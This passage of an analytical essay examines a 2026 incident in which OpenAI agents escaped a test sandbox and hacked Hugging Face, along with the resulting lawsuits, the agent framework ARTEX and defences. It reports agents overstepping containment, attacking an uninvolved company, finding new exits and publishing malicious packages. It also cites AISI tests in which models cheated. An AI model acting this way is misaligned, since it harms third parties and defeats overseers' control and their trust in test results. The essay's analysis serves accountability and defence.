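The descriptions overlap, and a person could reasonably accept three of them at once. Newton similarly says that AI companies can be responsible for their models without fully controlling them.

### Shut-off powers or inspections

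Klonick, who teaches law at St. John's University, argues that the description matters because lawmakers choose remedies to fit it. If the problem is described as a machine too powerful to contain, the obvious remedy is a way to switch it off. The day after OpenAI admitted responsibility, two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, announced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require large AI companies to be able to shut down, slow or suspend their systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day.

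Klonick sees different problems in the incident. A company disabled its own safeguards, contained its tests badly and harmed an outsider, while facing no external oversight, no clear liability and no duty to disclose the tests beforehand. Klonick would rather have compulsory incident reports, independent audits of testing, security standards for internal tests, and liability for harm to third parties. Most existing and proposed rules do not cover models that a company uses only internally, and this incident began with internal use. Klonick also worries that a poor choice would be hard to reverse, citing cookie notices, which websites still show although they achieve little. Klonick accuses OpenAI of hype as well, but the argument for these remedies does not depend on OpenAI's motives.

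The incident supports much of this. OpenAI could have stopped its agents on any day in June or July. A shut-off switch would not have helped, because OpenAI missed or dismissed the warnings and saw no reason to use one. OpenAI later announced that it had begun monitoring an agent's full sequence of actions rather than each step alone. Stephen Casper of Harvard's Kennedy School told Scientific American that this should be standard, and was surprised that OpenAI had not already been doing it.

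But Klonick goes too far in claiming that the frightening description "systematically selects for the wrong regulatory responses". The Kill Switch Act would also make companies report safety incidents, as Klonick acknowledges when summarizing it. Lieu presented the bill as an answer both to models that have "gone rogue" and to models that "had insufficient guardrails", in a statement quoted in the blogger thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*. A coalition of 15 states responded differently, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. It demanded transparency and accountability from OpenAI, which is close to what Klonick wants.

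Klonick's claim that the models escaped "because someone left the door open" is too simple. The agents used previously unknown flaws, and after OpenAI closed one way out, they soon found another. An auditor might well have objected to the shared service but would probably have missed the flaws. Where containment can fail in unforeseen ways, it is worth having a reliable way to stop everything quickly, provided that someone is watching.

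Neither remedy would affect most of the attackers in the invented table. A shut-off switch in San Francisco can't stop someone who runs ARTEX with a downloaded model, and that person won't submit to audits.

Under the OpenAI safety framework that Newton quotes, classifying a model's hacking ability as "critical" requires the company to halt further development of that model until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model is critical if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. Newton thought this seemed to have happened. The incident alone does not meet the definition, because one break-in does not amount to "many hardened systems", though the model itself might. Newton asked OpenAI whether it qualified and got no reply.

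### California's case against OpenAI

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI over the break-in on 16 November. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. He argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

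The choice of description matters because people are generally negligent only if they fail to take reasonable care against a harm they could have foreseen. OpenAI has a decent excuse if no sensible company would have expected what the agents did, but a poor one if it had weeks of warning. Bonta is suing under California's law against unfair business practices and for public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers the public at large, rather than for negligence. But his accusation that OpenAI knew of the danger and took too little care is typical of a negligence case. Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

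The best evidence for it is the list of missed signals, which Jackson and Ford (2026) trace back to late May in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*. Bonta adds that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This figure is harder to weigh without knowing when OpenAI learned of the incidents and what they involved. Incidents it knew about before July would show that it should have expected trouble, while those it discovered afterwards would show much less about what it knew then. "Losing control" could also cover anything from one agent opening a forbidden web page to the attack on Hugging Face. Bonta says that OpenAI has refused to provide the details that would settle these questions.

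*California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, objecting that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge" that every major AI lab has identified. That may be a reasonable complaint about fairness, but it is a risky defence, because the more common the problem was among AI companies, the more reason OpenAI had to prepare for it. In July OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented", which suggests that nobody could have seen it coming. The two statements are consistent only if the other companies discovered the problem later.

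State of California's *California AB 316* (2025) bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The ban took effect in January 2026, and the law firm Baker Botts describes it as narrow. Defendants may still present evidence about whether the harm was foreseeable, what caused it and how far others were to blame. Where the law applies, a company in OpenAI's position could not defend itself by arguing that the model acted autonomously, but it could still argue that the model's actions were unforeseeable.

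The word "rogue" does not necessarily help a defendant either. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that a public interest law group had already sued OpenAI, alleging that the company knew hundreds of agents had gone rogue and that it failed to control them. Similarly, a dog that bites someone acts by itself, but its owner is in a worse position if they knew it was likely to bite.

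Bonta also argues that businesses and public bodies should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. This is persuasive as a point about fairness, but it is poor guidance for anyone running a neglected portal. A court ruling that OpenAI must pay for one incident would not by itself make the portal safer from the next. In the invented table, criminals cause 20 times as many break-ins at such portals as hacking tests do, and few of those criminals will ever pay compensation.

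### "AI-generated", "AI-assisted" and "autonomous"

Officials have used a different vocabulary for the attacks since August. Such a label is useful to an owner if it gives information about one of the three factors in the product.

The European Commission called the attack on its systems "AI-generated", which explains very little about how AI was used. The term could mean that a person used AI to write malicious code or deceptive emails and did the rest by hand, or equally that agents ran the whole campaign.

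CERT-In calls the attacks behind the unauthorised payments at Indian banks "AI-assisted", a term that is just as broad. It doesn't specify how much a person had to do, and the amount of human work required limits how many runs one attacker can start.

An agent may be called "autonomous" because it carries out an attack without a person approving each step, or because it attacks something that nobody told it to attack. Recorded Future uses the first sense when it gives OpenAI's models the highest level on its autonomy scale for completing an attack from beginning to end. An ARTEX agent could be just as autonomous in this sense if its user chose the victim and then left the agent to run. The first kind of autonomy lets each attacker start more runs, while the second, seen at Hugging Face, increases the share of runs that attack somebody when no attacker is involved. A reader who confuses the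 two may conclude that ARTEX picks its own victims, or that a company is safe from agents if nobody wants to attack it.

Whether an attack used an AI agent or only a script that an AI model wrote can affect its chance of success more than whether the AI was "rogue". An agent can adapt in ways a script cannot. The script may do just as well against a popular product with a well-known flaw, but the agent has a large advantage against a portal that one firm commissioned for itself. The owner of an unusual system therefore has good reason to ask which of the two an "AI-generated" attack involved.

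Governments could avoid most of this confusion by reporting who chose the target, how often a person intervened, and how the intruder got in. The last of these is the most useful to a system's owner because it shows what to fix. The FBI's alert on ARTEX lists entry points without identifying the victims.

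## How far should the warnings be discounted for the interests behind them?

Governments and companies rarely publish enough about an attack for outsiders to check what happened, so readers tend to judge a warning by who issued it. Nearly everyone who warns about AI agents has something to gain from being believed. AI companies sell models that find flaws, security firms sell protection, and government agencies want budgets and powers. An interest is a good reason to believe a claim less, but how much less depends on what else supports the claim. Interest alone therefore doesn't justify ignoring the warnings, as some readers do.

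### What each source gains

The same organisation may gain from exaggerating one incident and from hiding another.

| Source | Gains from alarm | Gains from silence |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Their models look powerful, and they can sell defensive products | Fewer lawsuits, rules and lost customers |
| Security vendors | Sales | Nobody learns which attacks their products missed |
| Incident responders | New clients | Existing clients keep their breaches private |
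| Government agencies | Budgets, powers and owners who act | Their own breaches stay hidden and investigations stay secret |
| Journalists | Readers | Good relations with sources |
| Sceptics with rival interests | A competitor looks careless | Lawmakers leave their own products alone |

The last row matters because people often assume that sceptics have no stake in the question. Six days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, the chip maker Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to promote open AI tools for defence. Platformer considers the alliance mostly a lobbying effort against limits on open-weight models. Anthropic has lobbied for restrictions on such models, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says it does not want to ban them as a category. OpenAI signed an Nvidia-led letter in favour of open models but has reportedly also lobbied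 for restrictions on Chinese ones. Companies with money at stake therefore argue both that open models are dangerous and that defenders need them.

Journalists can profit from publicizing a scare and then from debunking it. In August 2025 TechRadar's *The first AI-powered ransomware has been spotted* told readers "why we should all be worried". Two months later the site ran an article that mocked a different claim about AI and ransomware and ended with a guide to the best antivirus software. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, media researcher Johannes Klingebiel gives a less cynical reason for poor coverage, which is that journalists on deadline repeat the framing of a press release.

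Incident responders see real victims, so they are better placed than most to judge the threat. Hogg (2026), in *Cyberattack responders are booked up as agentic AI attacks surge*, reports that Greg Davison spent a weekend in November taking calls from companies hit by AI-enabled attacks, and that the response firms he asked for help were at capacity. The shortage of responders could have come from a surge of attacks by agents, a surge of attacks of every kind, or many nervous companies calling at once.

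### Criti-hype

The historian Lee Vinsel uses the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims about what its technology can do but presents the effects as harmful. When a company says its product will transform the world and a critic replies that it will destroy the world, both tell investors that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Vinsel has also complained that critics neglect present harms. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises a 2024 essay in which he criticised researchers who denounce technology's injustices but study the latest hyped inventions, which few people use yet.

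Klonick applies the term to OpenAI's first statement about Hugging Face. On this reading, the apology was also an advertisement, because it described models so capable that they had hacked a real company by accident. Hugging Face then became a customer by joining OpenAI's programme for trusted security users. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Klonick explicitly does not claim that OpenAI arranged the break-in.

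Other security specialists noticed the same tone. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, told Straight Arrow that the statement was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Heather Ceylan, head of information security at the software company Box, pointed out that Hugging Face looked good too. *Quick notes on the OpenAI-Hugging face cyberattack*, a newsletter post, objects that nearly all the early information came from "invested and biased sources".

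Klonick is probably right about the first statement, which called the incident "unprecedented" and left out the warnings OpenAI had missed since May. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found the same statement too calm. In *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, he argues that OpenAI treated the matter as an ordinary security problem partly to avoid accusations of hype. Careful readers have found the statement both boastful and timid, so its tone is not much use for deciding what happened.

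### Was the break-in a marketing stunt?

Some people went further than Klonick and said the incident was fake or staged. Newton, whose partner works at a rival of OpenAI, rejects that charge. He takes more seriously the weaker claim that OpenAI might benefit from presenting a security failure as proof of ability, but he doubts that any benefit outweighs the risk of a model that might attack other companies. Mowshowitz mocks the accusers for treating harm a company did to itself as marketing.

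The strongest reply to the claim that the break-in was a publicity stunt is that Hugging Face reported it to the police before it knew who was responsible. According to a post quoted in Weiß's *Natürlich war es kein PR-Stunt* (2026), a stunt would mean that either Hugging Face lied to the police or OpenAI thought it good business to give another company grounds for a criminal complaint. Weiß also shows how easily errors enter the record. Klonick credits Mowshowitz with the line that the attack was "not a marketing pitch", followed by an insult, but Mowshowitz was quoting Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety.

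A confession is normally good evidence because it harms the speaker's interests, but this defence of OpenAI's honesty is weaker here. Hugging Face had already gone public and called the police, and Jim Babcock, whom Mowshowitz quotes, observes that OpenAI had no real choice about confessing. The confession therefore does not show that OpenAI would disclose an incident nobody else had noticed. In *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace*, linch infers that there may be other major incidents the public does not know about. On that view, the interests of AI companies make the public record too reassuring.

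Independent tests also fit OpenAI's account. According to Mowshowitz, AISI, a government laboratory that does not sell models, found that Claude Mythos Preview tried to cheat on 7.8% of its tests and GPT-5.6 Sol on 12.6%. Anyone who holds the stunt theory would need to explain why models from two competing companies behaved similarly in AISI's tests.

Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher quoted by Willison, believes that an open-weight model from 2025 with a good attack framework could have escaped a similar sandbox and hacked into most networks. This is a guess, and it may underrate the new flaws that OpenAI's agents found. If Ptacek is right, the break-in does little to show that OpenAI's models are unusually capable, but it is more worrying for owners of ordinary networks, because attackers have been able to download models of that kind for a year or more.

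### The 80% paper

Some alarming claims have been wrong. For example, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from a research programme at the MIT Sloan business school, claimed that AI drove 2,272 of the 2,811 ransomware attacks recorded in 2023 and 2024, or 80.83%.

The paper lists eight ransomware groups that it considers "AI-enabled", and their attacks add up to exactly its total of 2,272. The researchers had counted every attack by these groups, whether or not AI played any part in it. The total therefore depends heavily on how the paper labels a few groups. LockBit alone accounted for 815 attacks, and removing it would have cut the figure from 81% to 52%.

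The evidence for the labels was poor. For four of the eight groups, responsible for 1,707 attacks, the paper cites advisories from CISA, the American cyber agency. According to Gooding (2025), in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*, none of those advisories mentions AI. For a fifth group, Akira, the paper cites a web page whose title describes the group as "poised" to use AI in 2025, after the period the paper covers. FunkSec, with 74 attacks, is the only group that the title of the cited source describes as already powered by AI. Counting FunkSec alone would have put the AI-powered share of attacks at 2.6%. The paper also describes WannaCry and NotPetya as AI-powered, although both were worms from 2017 that followed fixed instructions.

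Two of the four authors worked for Safe Security, which sells an AI system for measuring cyber risk, and the paper advised executives to embrace AI to manage that risk. Companies also pay to take part in the MIT programme. Gooding's employer, Socket, also sells security software, but readers can check her criticism against the paper's footnotes without trusting her.

The paper is dated April 2025. In September, Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that the statistic "isn't theoretical". MIT Sloan took the paper down only at the end of October, after the security researcher Kevin Beaumont called it "absolutely ridiculous", as TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports. Michael Siegel, a co-author, replied that its main points were that AI use in ransomware was growing and that somebody should find a way to measure it. Those points are reasonable, but the paper's title gave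 a figure of 80%. MIT Sloan's own article on the subject, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, now carries a note that the editors have removed references to the paper.

### The university prototype

On 27 August 2025 the Slovak security firm ESET (2025) announced the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it called PromptLock. The program used an open-weight model to write malicious scripts on the victim's machine. ESET had found it on VirusTotal, a service where people upload suspicious files for examination.

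Doctoral candidate Md Raz and colleagues at New York University built the ransomware as a research project to show that a language model could carry out a whole attack, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. The team had uploaded it during testing, and ESET did not know where it came from, Infosecurity Magazine reports.

ESET made a smaller mistake than the MIT paper. It said from the start that it had not seen PromptLock in real attacks and thought it was probably a proof of concept, and it added a correction within a week. But its press release also called the threat "very real", and many readers will have remembered that part. ESET still describes PromptLock as the first known AI-powered ransomware, which is a fair description of the program, though no criminals were known to be using it.

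ESET also published digital fingerprints of seven samples. That autumn, people complained that Anthropic's report on Chinese espionage lacked this kind of technical detail. ESET's fingerprints proved that the program existed, but not who had written it or whether anyone had used it on a victim.

### The outages of November 2026

In the week from 12 November 2026, Microsoft's email service, several large banks, United Airlines and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had outages. The FBI published its alert about ARTEX on the 13th, the day the FAA stopped flights across the country for more than four hours. A post sharing the alert from the bureau's Dallas office drew more than five million views. Raw Story's *'Seems like something'* (2026) called the alert an "FBI outage warning" in its headline, and Senator Josh Hawley said that unconnected outages would be "the greatest coincidence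 in the history of the world".

Newsweek's *What is ARTEX? What to know about FBI's recent AI warning* (2026) found no evidence linking any of the outages to ARTEX. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) collected the separate causes that the organisations gave. Chase blamed a software bug, and Microsoft blamed a months-old bug combined with heavy traffic and reduced capacity. The FAA said that a flood of network traffic had destabilised older equipment.

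These explanations are not conclusive, because a company may prefer admitting to a bug over admitting to a break-in, and the outage figures are more useful. Downdetector, a service that collects complaints about outages, received nearly six million reports from the United States in seven days, the most for any week in a year. But over the previous 30 days it had recorded three major outages, fewer than the typical five. Hawley's coincidence therefore looks much less remarkable over a month than over a week.

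Sabin (2026) reports in *Bots amplified conspiracy theories and panic about recent tech outages* that suspected bots wrote about 30% of the posts promoting conspiracy theories. An invented statement by Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, also encouraged talk of North Korean and Russian hackers. The bots probably mattered less than the headline suggests, because during an outage at the software company Workday they wrote 34% of conspiratorial posts but also 27% of the others. PeakMetrics, which supplied the figures, sells social media monitoring.

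AI may still have played a part in the outages. Walker reports that organisations are hurrying to fix flaws before attackers use AI to exploit them, and that hurried changes cause failures. Markwayne Mullin, the Homeland Security Secretary, suggested in Edwards's *DHS Says AI Could Be Responsible For Outages* that older systems could not keep up with software that AI rewrites quickly. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, disagrees and thinks the outages were ordinary cascading failures, in which one overloaded part overloads the next. If Walker's explanation is right, the warnings about agents may have contributed to some outages by making organisations rush their fixes.

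### Six checks

These cases suggest a way of weighing a new claim about AI agents.

1. **Interest.** Ask what the source gains if people believe the claim, and what it would gain if nobody heard about the incident.
2. **Cost.** A statement that harms its source deserves more trust, unless the source was forced to make it. DeBolt (2026), in *Stop asking whether AI can run an entire attack*, a paid article by a company that sells intelligence on criminals, concedes that its analysts found "limited evidence" of consistently successful, fully autonomous intrusions. That sentence is more credible than the rest of the advertisement because it does not help to sell anything.
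3. **Technical indicators.** Look for logs, addresses or file fingerprints that other people can check, and ask exactly what they establish.
4. **Confirmation.** A victim or authority with its own records adds a great deal. Ten news sites that repeat one press release add nothing.
5. **Denominator.** Find out how many attacks, systems or attempts the number comes from, and how the source decided which ones to count.
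6. **Independent tests.** Check whether agents have done something similar for a tester who does not profit from the result. A test can show that an attack is possible, but not that it happened.

Surveys often fail the fifth check in a way that is easy to miss. Gooding describes one, sponsored by the security firm CrowdStrike, in which 38% of 1,100 security leaders named AI-enabled ransomware as their top concern. The denominator is clear, but the percentage measures how many leaders are worried, not how many attacks occur.

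### Why an interested claim is still evidence

A likelihood ratio can quantify the effect of an interest. It is the chance that a source would make a claim if the claim were true, divided by the chance that the source would make it if it were false. Multiplying the prior odds that the claim is true by this ratio gives the odds after the source has made it.

Suppose somebody has broken into a company, and a reader thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that an agent did most of the work. Somebody then announces that an agent did. The figures in this example are invented.

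| Who says it was an agent | Chance of saying so if true | Chance of saying so if false | Likelihood ratio | Reader's estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A firm that always blames agents | 90% | 90% | 1 | 20% |
| A vendor that often blames agents | 90% | 45% | 2 | 33% |
| An investigator with nothing to gain | 90% | 9% | 10 | 71% |
| The victim, which dislikes publicity | 30% | 1% | 30 | 88% |

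The vendor's claim is weak evidence. It raises the estimate from 20% to 33%, while the same claim from the investigator raises it to 71%. The estimate would rise to 50% if a second vendor of the same kind made the claim from its own records. If the second vendor had only repeated the first one's report, the estimate would stay at 33%.

A victim's silence is also weak evidence. This victim would stay quiet 70% of the time even if an agent had attacked it, so its silence lowers the estimated probability of such an attack only from 20% to 15%. The European Commission, for instance, stayed quiet for four weeks.

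In practice, the hardest number to estimate is how often a source would warn without cause. One clue is whether the source has ever reported finding little evidence of a threat. DeBolt's company, Intel 471, said in October 2025 that it saw limited evidence of AI tools in criminal markets, and changed its view a year later as ARTEX spread. Google likewise reported no fully autonomous attack pipeline until November. Both could have warned earlier and didn't, so their later warnings are stronger evidence than those of a source that has given the same warning every year.

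### The checks applied

The last column of this table is a judgement and not a score, because one bad failure can outweigh several passes.

| Claim | Interest and cost | Indicators | Confirmation | Denominator | Independent tests | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks in 2023–24 | Two authors' employer sells AI security; no cost | None | None; cited advisories do not mention AI | 2,811 attacks, but no sound rule for which involved AI | None that supports the figure | Reject the figure |
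| PromptLock was criminals' work | ESET sells security software; no cost | File fingerprints | Its real creators came forward | No known victims | The prototype showed that the method works | False, though the method is real |
| ARTEX caused the November outages | Attention for those who spread it; no cost | None | Companies gave other causes | Three major outages in 30 days, against a typical five | None relevant | No good reason to believe it |
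| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face unprompted | Makes OpenAI's models look powerful; led to lawsuits | Thousands of recorded actions | The victim and outside investigators | About 700 of at least tens of thousands of agents | AISI saw similar behaviour | Accept |
| Claude did 80–90% of the work in the 2025 espionage case | Makes Claude look capable; admits misuse and invented results | None published with the report | None from outside Anthropic | About 30 targets, but a rough measure of "work" | Later models completed whole break-ins | Accept that agents did much of it; treat the figure as rough |
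| AI-assisted attacks have risen markedly since September 2026 | The NCSC wants owners to act; little cost | Mostly secret | Several other governments report attacks | None | Agents can do what it describes | A rise is likely, but its size is unknown |

Anthropic's espionage claim and the MIT paper both gave a figure of about 80%, came from interested sources and lacked technical indicators. But Anthropic based its figure on requests it could see its model receiving, whereas the MIT paper inferred AI use from the name of the group.

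The NCSC's claim depends most on trust in the source. The agency has corrected itself before in a way that made the threat seem smaller, when officials conceded in early November that nobody had yet seen exploitation rise to match the rise in discovered flaws. The FBI's record is more mixed. It overstated the ConnectWise case, but its later wording was closer to Microsoft's account, which is some reason to trust the rest of the alert.

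### The opposite mistake

A motive to exaggerate does not show that a claim is false. Hearing the claim should make us think it less likely only if the source would make it more often when it was false than when it was true, which is a likelihood ratio below 1. Few sources are like this, though a company that lost its data through a default password might come close, because blaming an unstoppable AI would be less embarrassing. But the company would presumably blame an AI agent at least as readily if there had really been one.

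Disproving a bad statistic only returns readers to the estimate they held before seeing it. Beaumont was right about the 80% paper, but in the same criticism, quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, he wrote that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing". He based this on what incident responders were seeing, and it was a fair description of most attacks in 2025, but it did not stay true. In July 2026 the security firm Sysdig documented a ransomware attack by an agent that, according to SoftwareSeni, failed to log in, worked out why and had a working alternative 31 seconds later. Sysdig sells security products, so its claims should be discounted as much as other vendors' claims, but by then agents had done similar things in AISI's tests.

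On Monday 16 November, while bank customers were struggling to log in, hackers used a flaw in Optimizely, a tool for improving websites, to put malicious code on the sites of at least 178 organisations, including CNN and Zoom. Nothing connects that attack to ARTEX or to the outages. But somebody who had seen the fake Dimon statement and the bots could easily have made the same mistake and dismissed all talk of hackers that week as nonsense.

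## Do ordinary defences still protect these systems?

The best argument against alarm comes from the NCSC, which has also issued many of the warnings. In its post of 24 November, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, three officials reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks but wrote that good security practice can prevent nearly everything the agency has seen. If they are right, an owner who requires logins and installs updates has little to fear from agents.

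The officials quoted by Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, asked for best practice, "modern cyber security approaches like zero trust" and the diligent use of technical controls. People often shorten this to "basic controls would have stopped it", but zero trust is not basic, and eight of the 11 American legacy systems that GAO singled out cannot adopt it. The officials also wrote that most of the weaknesses can still be patched, so some presumably cannot.

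The claim covers only attacks that the NCSC knows about, and it is less likely to hear about an intruder who quietly uses a new method than one who noisily guesses passwords. In eight of the 12 cases that technology companies described, attackers relied mainly on logins, exposed pages or published flaws. That is two-thirds rather than nearly all, although companies tend to publish unusual cases.

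The NCSC has good grounds for saying that owners could avoid most of the risk, but the risk may still be large. Organisations take a median of 87 days to fix flaws that attackers are already using, and a break-in through a default password can do as much damage as one through a zero-day flaw.

### What each control closes

*UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the NCSC has seen agents exploit default passwords, missing logins, configuration errors, credentials that programmers published by mistake, and flaws in the interfaces through which programs exchange data. The FBI's list for ARTEX is similar. Six ordinary controls deal with most of these weaknesses.

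| Control | Observed weakness it closes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Removing systems from the internet | Exposed management pages, forgotten portals | Intruders who are already inside the network |
| Requiring logins, with a second proof of identity | Missing logins, default and weak passwords | Staff who approve a deceptive login request |
| Replacing exposed credentials | Keys left in public code, web pages and old files | The next key that somebody leaves there |
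| Updating | Published flaws | Zero-days, and systems with no update |
| Separating networks | Movement from one weak machine to the rest | Connections that the work still requires |
| Automatic containment | Break-ins that finish before anyone responds | Damage done before detection |

An organisation that exposes a credential has to cancel it and issue a new one, because somebody may have copied it before it was deleted. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX to search GitHub for application secrets, which let the holder act with the permissions an organisation has granted to the application. Constantin's *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (2026) reports that the FBI urged companies, in a notice of 5 December, to replace permanent machine credentials. A key that expires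 after an hour will no longer work if an agent finds it years later in an old file.

Some controls also suit well-maintained systems whose permissions assume a human user. The NCSC recommends limits on how fast any account, access token or logged-in session can make requests. If the insurance company let each clerk open 100 files a day, an agent with one clerk's credential would need more than five years to copy 200,000 files. The FBI wants a person to approve payments. This might have stopped the unauthorised transfers at Indian banks, if the person had checked the altered records against another source.

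Customers of a compromised supplier have fewer options. A ConnectWise customer could have avoided the October attack only by not using Cloud Backup. If ordinary controls could have prevented the attack, ConnectWise would have had to apply them.

Ordinary controls are hard to apply everywhere. Suppose an organisation has 200 machines facing the internet, and each has a 99% chance of being set up correctly, independently of the others. The chance that all 200 are correct is 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%. A human intruder might never try a misconfigured machine, but an agent can try all 200. If the organisation takes 150 machines off the internet, the chance that the remaining 50 are all correct is 61%. This is a good reason for the NCSC to put removal first in its December advice.

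### Substitutes for an update

"We all have systems we can't patch," Paul Chichester of the NCSC said, according to Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”*. He expects network design to become an important part of the answer. Owners can often apply the other controls to the network around such a system. Each of the four main substitutes for patching can fail.

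Isolating a system by cutting its connections is easy, but it is inconvenient for as long as it lasts. Isolation tends to fail when somebody restores a connection to save trouble or brings in malicious software on a memory stick.

A protective gateway is a modern computer that sits between the old one and anyone trying to reach it. It checks who is asking and passes on only the kinds of request that the work requires. The NCSC similarly suggests moving many internet-facing systems behind a corporate VPN or a service that checks identities, according to KBY Technologies. But the gateway is itself an edge device, which is often where intruders start. Its owner has to update it promptly and may need to treat it as a legacy system in ten years.

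Old machines often cannot run current security software, so they usually have to be monitored from outside. Monitoring does not prevent a break-in, and it is useless if nobody acts on the alerts.

Replacing a legacy system removes its old weaknesses but usually costs the most, and it can go badly, as the modernisation of American veterans' health records did. According to The Record, the NCSC has warned that owners may have to give up some legacy technology if they cannot secure it.

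### An old computer at a water plant

Suppose a small water company controls the pumps and chlorine dosing at one plant from a computer it bought in 2010. The computer runs an operating system that its maker no longer supports, and the control software does not work on a newer one. An engineer logs in from home with a password that four people share.

All the figures in the table are invented. The last two columns spread the set-up cost over ten years, then add the running cost and the average loss from break-ins, assuming each break-in costs £400,000. The chances of a break-in shown are for a world with agents. The column for the time before agents assumes these chances were a fifth as high.

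| Choice | Set-up cost | Extra running cost a year | Chance of a break-in a year | Average yearly cost before agents | Average yearly cost with agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | £0 | £0 | 10% | £8,000 | £40,000 |
| Disconnect it | £1,000 | £12,000 | 1% | £12,900 | £16,100 |
| Add a gateway | £20,000 | £5,000 | 2% | £8,600 | £15,000 |
| Add a gateway and monitoring | £30,000 | £20,000 | 1% | £23,800 | £27,000 |
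| Replace it | £300,000 | £5,000 | 1% | £35,800 | £39,000 |

Before agents, doing nothing was slightly cheaper than the alternatives, so the company's neglect was reasonable. With agents, doing nothing is the most expensive option and the gateway is the cheapest. Replacement costs only slightly less than doing nothing, so a company that considered only those two options might well leave the computer alone.

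These figures include only the company's own losses. If a break-in also cost the public £2 million, disconnecting the computer would be the best choice, at about £36,000 a year compared with £55,000 for the gateway. The company would not pay most of that extra cost, so it might still choose the gateway unless a regulator objected.

Disconnecting the computer also has a safety drawback. If a pump fails at night, the engineer may need 40 minutes to drive to the plant instead of two minutes to log in. A one-way link, hardware that can carry readings out but no commands in, would at least let the engineer know when to go. The company could also fit a dosing pump too small to add a harmful amount of chlorine, which would protect customers against intruders, software bugs and mistakes by tired engineers.

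### Noise and time to react

Defenders currently have some advantages. Agentic frameworks produce a lot of traffic, which may trigger alerts. In the intrusions that prompted the FBI's November alert, security software on individual machines (endpoint protection) blocked the agents' attempts to reach the servers that control accounts.

Old machines benefit least from the second advantage. The FBI also found that agents had listed which Windows machines lacked a particular endpoint protection product. The water company's control computer would probably be on such a list, because current security software often does not support old operating systems.

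Noise helps defenders only if somebody acts on it in time. Eric Loui, an analyst at the security firm CrowdStrike, described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the attacker named the target, asked an AI agent for a way in, and gave hardly any other instructions. According to Johnson, the agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes, and it was a type of flaw that programmers have known how to prevent for decades. The case supports the NCSC's claim about prevention, but it also shows how little time a victim has once prevention fails.

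Working hours make this worse. Suppose a break-in takes three hours and is equally likely to start at any time, and the victim's staff work eight hours a day, five days a week. Staff will be at work during it only if it starts in 55 of the week's 168 hours, so about two-thirds of such break-ins will begin and end with nobody at work. A break-in that takes two weeks will always overlap with working hours.

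The FBI therefore wants basic containment to run automatically, including cancelling stolen credentials and isolating systems, with staff reviewing it afterwards. At the water plant, isolating the wrong machine could stop the pumps. The company would do better to have the gateway cut the outside connection while the control computer keeps running.

The NCSC warns that the attacks may not stay as noisy and easy to detect as they are now. Analysts told Johnson that hackers increasingly build custom software for each attack, which makes it harder to recognise them by their tools. The FBI's December notice lists 102 internet addresses connected with the attacks, but cloud companies reassign addresses, so the list will go out of date.

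People can also notice an attack without understanding it. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of program code, with malicious packages. Heaton (2026) writes in *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers* that nobody worked out who was behind the attack until September.

### The patch wave

The expected rush of urgent fixes, which Whitehouse calls the "patch wave", seems to have started. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Each fix removes a known flaw but can also break something. Former security officials have warned that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase the risk of downtime, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies,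 businesses maintain critical systems*.

The November outages are disputed evidence for this. Banks and the National Security Agency reportedly blamed the outages on rushed fixes to flaws that AI had found (Stanciuc (2026), *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*). Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, also attributes some failures to such fixes. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, counts seven outages in six days and says that most came from an upgrade or fix that went wrong. "Most" may be too strong, since Microsoft and the FAA both partly blamed heavy traffic.

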